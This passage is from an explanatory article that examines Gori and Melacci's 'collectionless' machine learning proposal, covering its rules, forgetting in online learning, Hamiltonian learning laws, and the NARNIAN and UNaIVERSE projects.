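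The political case for edge devices therefore depends on whether small agents that never pool their data can become good enough for people to choose them over a model in a data center. Unease alone is unlikely to persuade many people to switch. Witten and his coauthors described the dangers of relying on search engines almost twenty years ago, and people kept using them because they worked so well.

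## Learning without stored data: what Gori says intelligence requires

Small agents that never pool their data would have to learn well from whatever happens around them. Gori thinks this is possible because animals do it. In the 2023 paper, Gori and Melacci argue that animals of every species learn to see without storing what they see. They believe vision depends on general principles of information that biology uses, so a machine living in its own visual environment could use them too. They offer this as a challenge to other researchers, and admit that it may at first look "quite ridiculous" compared with the results of deep learning.

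Gori and Melacci add that part of AI already works without data collections. Symbolic AI programs reason with explicit facts and rules. A route planner, for example, needs a map and a search method but no record of earlier drives. They would like machine learning to do without data collections too.

### Three rules and a small buffer

Gori and Melacci set out the collectionless principle as three rules:

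1. **No stored data collections.** An agent may read a collection as a sequence and learn as it goes, but it may not keep the collection for later training.
2. **No stored sensor history.** An agent may not save what its camera or microphone picked up.
3. **No stored history of internal states.** An agent may not save its network's responses to the pictures in place of the pictures.

An agent may keep what it has learned, as weights or as logical statements. Gori and Melacci call their position purposely extreme. They hope that an agent with no recordings will have to develop a more abstract memory of its own.

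The rules allow a small buffer of fixed size, which computer scientists write as O(1). Suppose a camera produces frames of 100 kilobytes each. An agent with a ten-frame buffer never stores more than 1 megabyte. An offline learner has stored 100 gigabytes after a million frames, or about 11 hours of video, and nearly 79 terabytes after a year of continuous filming.

However, O(1) doesn't limit how large the fixed amount may be. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned to play Atari games by keeping the last million frames and training on random samples from them. Its store never grew beyond that, so it also satisfied O(1), though it trained much as an offline learner does. Gori and Melacci clearly want something stricter. They describe even a short sliding window of recent data as a degenerate case that might help in the transition to real collectionless agents. A maximum number of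 seconds would have expressed this better than O(1) does.

### Time, people and other agents

Gori and Melacci want physical time to have the leading role in learning. Many networks already process data in sequence, but they count steps, so their output is the same whether a second or a week passes between one word and the next. Elapsed time matters a great deal for a robot watching a pan of milk on the stove. The milk also keeps heating while the robot computes, so a correct answer can come too late.

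Either the agent or its human teacher could start a lesson. An agent could also read a book or watch a film faster than a person can, and go through it more than once.

Agents would also learn from each other. Millions of people use the same copy of a popular LLM, whereas collectionless agents would develop in different environments and so come to differ. Gori and Melacci consider this an advantage, because agents with different experience can teach each other and evolution can select among them. They expect structures inherited over generations of agents to provide some of what LLMs get from pretraining.

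Inheritance complicates the comparison with animals. A newborn foal can stand and avoid obstacles within hours because hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped its brain. Its few hours of experience are therefore a poor measure of the information needed to produce those abilities.

### How a learner forgets

Forgetting is the main technical obstacle, and it appears even in a learner with a single weight. Let the weight w be the learner's prediction of a number y, and let the error be ½(w − y)². With a step size of 0.1, the online rule is

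w_new = w − 0.1 · (w − y) = 0.9w + 0.1y.

The weight starts at 0. The learner sees y = 0 for 50 steps, and nothing changes. Then it sees y = 1 for 50 steps. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so w ends at 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.995. An offline learner that keeps all 100 values and minimizes the average error settles at their mean, 0.5. The same values in other orders give different results online:

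| Order of the 100 values | Final weight, online | Final weight, offline |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty 0s, then fifty 1s | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Fifty 1s, then fifty 0s | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 in turn | 0.526 | 0.5 |

The online learner in the first row has almost completely forgotten the zeros. Its average error over all 100 values is 0.247, about twice the offline learner's 0.125. But if the world has changed and y stays at 1, the online learner's error is close to zero, while the offline learner's remains 0.125. A smaller step would slow both forgetting and learning. With a step of 0.01, the weight reaches only 0.395 after the fifty 1s.

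Throwing data away doesn't always cause forgetting. If the learner also counts the values it has seen and uses a step of 1 divided by the count, w is always the exact mean of the values so far. w ends at 0.5 whatever order the values arrive in, and the learner stores only two numbers. This works because the count and the current mean are all the learner needs from past data to compute the next mean. Nobody has found an equally small and exact summary of what a large network would need from its past data.

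A large network also has to do more than find an average. If the zeros came by day and the ones by night, the average, 0.5, would always be wrong. A network with enough weights can represent both the daytime and nighttime answers, but a long run of night data could make it forget the daytime one.

### What brains, libraries and weights keep

Brains seem to limit forgetting partly by replaying past experience. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for new memories, tended to be active together during sleep if they had been active together while the rat explored. Later experiments found that the cells can replay a whole route in order, much faster than the rat ran it. In 1995 McNaughton and two colleagues proposed that this replay lets the brain mix new experience with old and so avoid catastrophic forgetting. An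 offline learner gets the same benefit from shuffling its data.

Gori and Melacci don't discuss replay in their paper. Replay weakens their argument from nature, because animals that revisit the past aren't evidence that learning is possible without doing so. But it doesn't refute them, because animals still learn without a complete recording. A rat probably stores the patterns in the connections between its cells, and the rules would let a network recreate old examples from its weights in a similar way. A network that saved its recent internal patterns to replay them would break the third rule if the store kept growing.

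Letting agents read outside collections is a bigger problem for the politics of the proposal. Gori and Melacci would let an agent use sources such as libraries of books and datasets from the Web, as long as they arrive as a stream and the agent has the ordinary permissions. Someone else must then keep the archive and can decide who reads it, so the concentration of data that Gori objects to would remain. A developer could even train an LLM on a single pass through text streamed from another company's servers and come close to obeying the rules as written.

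Discarding raw data doesn't guarantee privacy either. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues needed only GPT-2 itself, an early LLM, to recover hundreds of passages from its training text, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. An agent that had spent years in someone's home could likewise retain the code for the burglar alarm. The code might also be harder to remove, because the agent would have no archive from which a developer could delete the record before retraining it.

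### The one-sample test

In the strictest version of the rules, the buffer holds one sample. Gori and Melacci propose a test in which an agent listens to a signal, such as music, for a certain time and then has to produce music with no further input. In a harder version, it hears a guitar and a piano together and has to play only one of them. In 2023 they knew of no machine learning agent that could generalize under the one-sample limit, though they thought nature offered plenty of examples.

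To see the difficulty, suppose a tune repeats the notes A, B, A, C. After an A, the next note may be B or C, and an agent that has only the current note can't tell which. It needs an internal state, a set of numbers that it updates at each step and that somehow records where it is in the tune. Melacci is leading a follow-up project, TINSELL, on networks with such a state. In the University of Siena's *Artificial Intelligence meets “Time”*, he describes the state as a compact memory and says that most of the project's hard problems concern memory that builds up over time.

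The state also has to remain stable when the input stops. If a network multiplies a number in its state by 0.99 at every step, almost nothing is left of it after 1,000 steps. If it multiplies by 1.01, the number grows to about 21,000 times its original size. To keep playing indefinitely, the network has to avoid both decay and runaway growth.

Training the state is harder still. When the agent plays a wrong note, the cause may lie in how it updated its state many notes earlier. The usual method, backpropagation through time, saves every state in the sequence and works backward through them, so its memory use grows with the length of the sequence. An older alternative carries the necessary derivatives forward instead. Its memory use is fixed, but a fully connected network of 1,000 neurons requires storing about a billion numbers.

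### Learning laws from physics

Gori's answer is to derive the rules of learning in the way physicists derive laws of motion. Betti and Gori (2024), in *Nature-Inspired Local Propagation*, start from a total cost over a period of time. Without its constants and weighting factors, the cost is

∫ [ ½|ẇ|² + ℓ ] dt,

where ẇ is the speed at which the weights change and ℓ is the error. A learner that minimizes this cost has to reduce its errors without changing its weights abruptly. The best path through time satisfies Hamilton's equations, which physicists use for planets and pendulums. In these equations every neuron and every weight has a partner variable, the costate, that measures how much a small change in it would affect the cost still to come.

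The resulting laws are local, so each neuron needs information only from its neighbors and the present moment. Betti and Gori prove that ordinary backpropagation is the limiting case in which signals cross the network infinitely fast. This supports Gori's belief that current methods are a special case of natural laws of learning.

But the equations give the best path only if the costates are zero at the end of the period, and an agent can't know its future. Betti and Gori show what may happen if it guesses the starting values. In their simplest example, the weight follows w″ + θw′ − w = 0, where θ is a positive constant. One solution grows exponentially, so with θ = 1 a small error in the starting values doubles about every 1.1 units of time. After 30 units it is more than a hundred million times as large.

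Betti and Gori propose to control this by reversing the sign of the equations from time to time, which amounts to briefly running them backward. They tested the method on a network of five neurons that had to follow a sine wave, and then a less predictable signal made of pieces of cosine waves and flat stretches. The network followed both, but the paper shows this only in plots, without error scores or a comparison with another method. They call the paper only a theoretical contribution and say real applications would take a substantial joint research effort.

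Later in 2024, in *An Introduction to Cognidynamics*, Gori was still planning to turn the equations into an algorithm, which he expected to be straightforward. He also concluded that an agent's inputs need filtering as it develops, because otherwise the learning problem isn't well defined.

*A Unified Framework for Neural Computation and Learning Over Time* (Melacci, Guidi and colleagues, 2024), which Gori coauthored, supplied a procedure that September. The method, Hamiltonian Learning, sets all the costates to zero at the start, reverses the sign of their equations and runs everything forward. It is no longer guaranteed to find the best path. The main experiment compared it with the standard training methods in PyTorch, a widely used software library, on several types of network, including image classifiers and a model that judged movie reviews. The final weights were identical in most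 cases and otherwise differed by no more than rounding error.

The match shows that the equations are sound and include ordinary training as a special case, but not that they can do anything ordinary training can't. To get the match, Melacci and his coauthors had to set aside the locality that makes the method attractive. With the momentum term switched off, their rule for a simple network is the same one that took the single weight to 0.995, so it forgets in the same way. They write that the method doesn't solve catastrophic forgetting, but they expect it to suit streams that change gradually, such as video. It can also save memory by recomputing a network's earlier outputs when it needs them.

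### From NARNIAN to a company

As a next step, Gori and Melacci announced NARNIAN (from "nature-inspired intelligent agents") on March 21, 2025. It is a software framework in which such agents interact and learn from live streams of data. Collectionless AI's *The NARNIAN Project* presents it as a substitute for the fixed datasets on which other researchers train and test their systems. The announcement describes the project's aims and design but gives no results.

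UNaIVERSE followed, and the technical report of November 20, 2025 describes six demonstrations on the network. It consists of "Worlds", communities that assign each agent a role and rules of behavior. In one World, a teacher streams images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and the students learn to recognize them. The teacher tests the students after each lesson. The student with the best result then labels more images and uses its answers to teach the others.

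Melacci and colleagues give scores only for this demonstration. A new student with random weights began with an error rate of 0.93, slightly worse than guessing. After 90 seconds and 12 lessons, its error rate was 0.26. Another run, with 26 lessons over 180 seconds, ended at 0.14. The lessons used only 50 training images of each digit, and they attach no importance to the exact figures. The students clearly learned, but without a baseline we can't tell whether the lessons from the best student helped. A baseline would have been easy to add, because the World has a role for students who skip those lessons. The teacher also streamed its images from a stored dataset, as the rules allow.

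A "School of Animals" tests forgetting. The teacher shows pictures of albatrosses, cheetahs and giraffes in separate lessons, and the exam covers all three. One student is an ordinary image network, and the other has extra units designed for continual learning. Melacci and colleagues write that the second remembers better, but they give no scores.

Two other demonstrations closely resemble the one-sample test. In one, a student receives the Wikipedia definition of "cat" one token at a time, many times over, and has to repeat it from memory. In the other, a student uses Hamiltonian Learning to reproduce signals and has to generalize a property such as their amplitude. These demonstrations also come without scores, so they don't show whether an agent can now pass the test, which none was known to pass in 2023. The cat exercise also illustrates the privacy problem, because a student that succeeds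 can recite the definition without having stored any text, and could do the same with a private letter.

The remaining two demonstrations rely on models that other developers trained offline. In one, a chatroom, Microsoft's small language model Phi-3 keeps the conversation going when people fall silent. UNaIVERSE accepts any kind of agent, and its creators write of reducing reliance on large central datasets, whereas the 2023 rules banned stored collections outright. This makes the network more useful today, but it also means UNaIVERSE could succeed as a product without showing that collectionless learning works.

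In *The new Web for Human-AI Agents*, UNaIVERSE s.r.l., a company Gori co-founded, advertises itself to industrial firms that want to run AI inside their own private networks. Its selling points include AI that keeps learning over time without static datasets. Gori therefore has an interest in whether people believe that this kind of learning works, and his own group has produced most of the evidence for it so far.

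The University of Siena also lists him as the academic proponent of two more AI spin-offs. Mentor developed a virtual assistant that helps staff handle calls and cases, and Yukai! offers a teaching platform with an AI agent that teachers guide. Gori has advised parliament on the field Yukai! works in.
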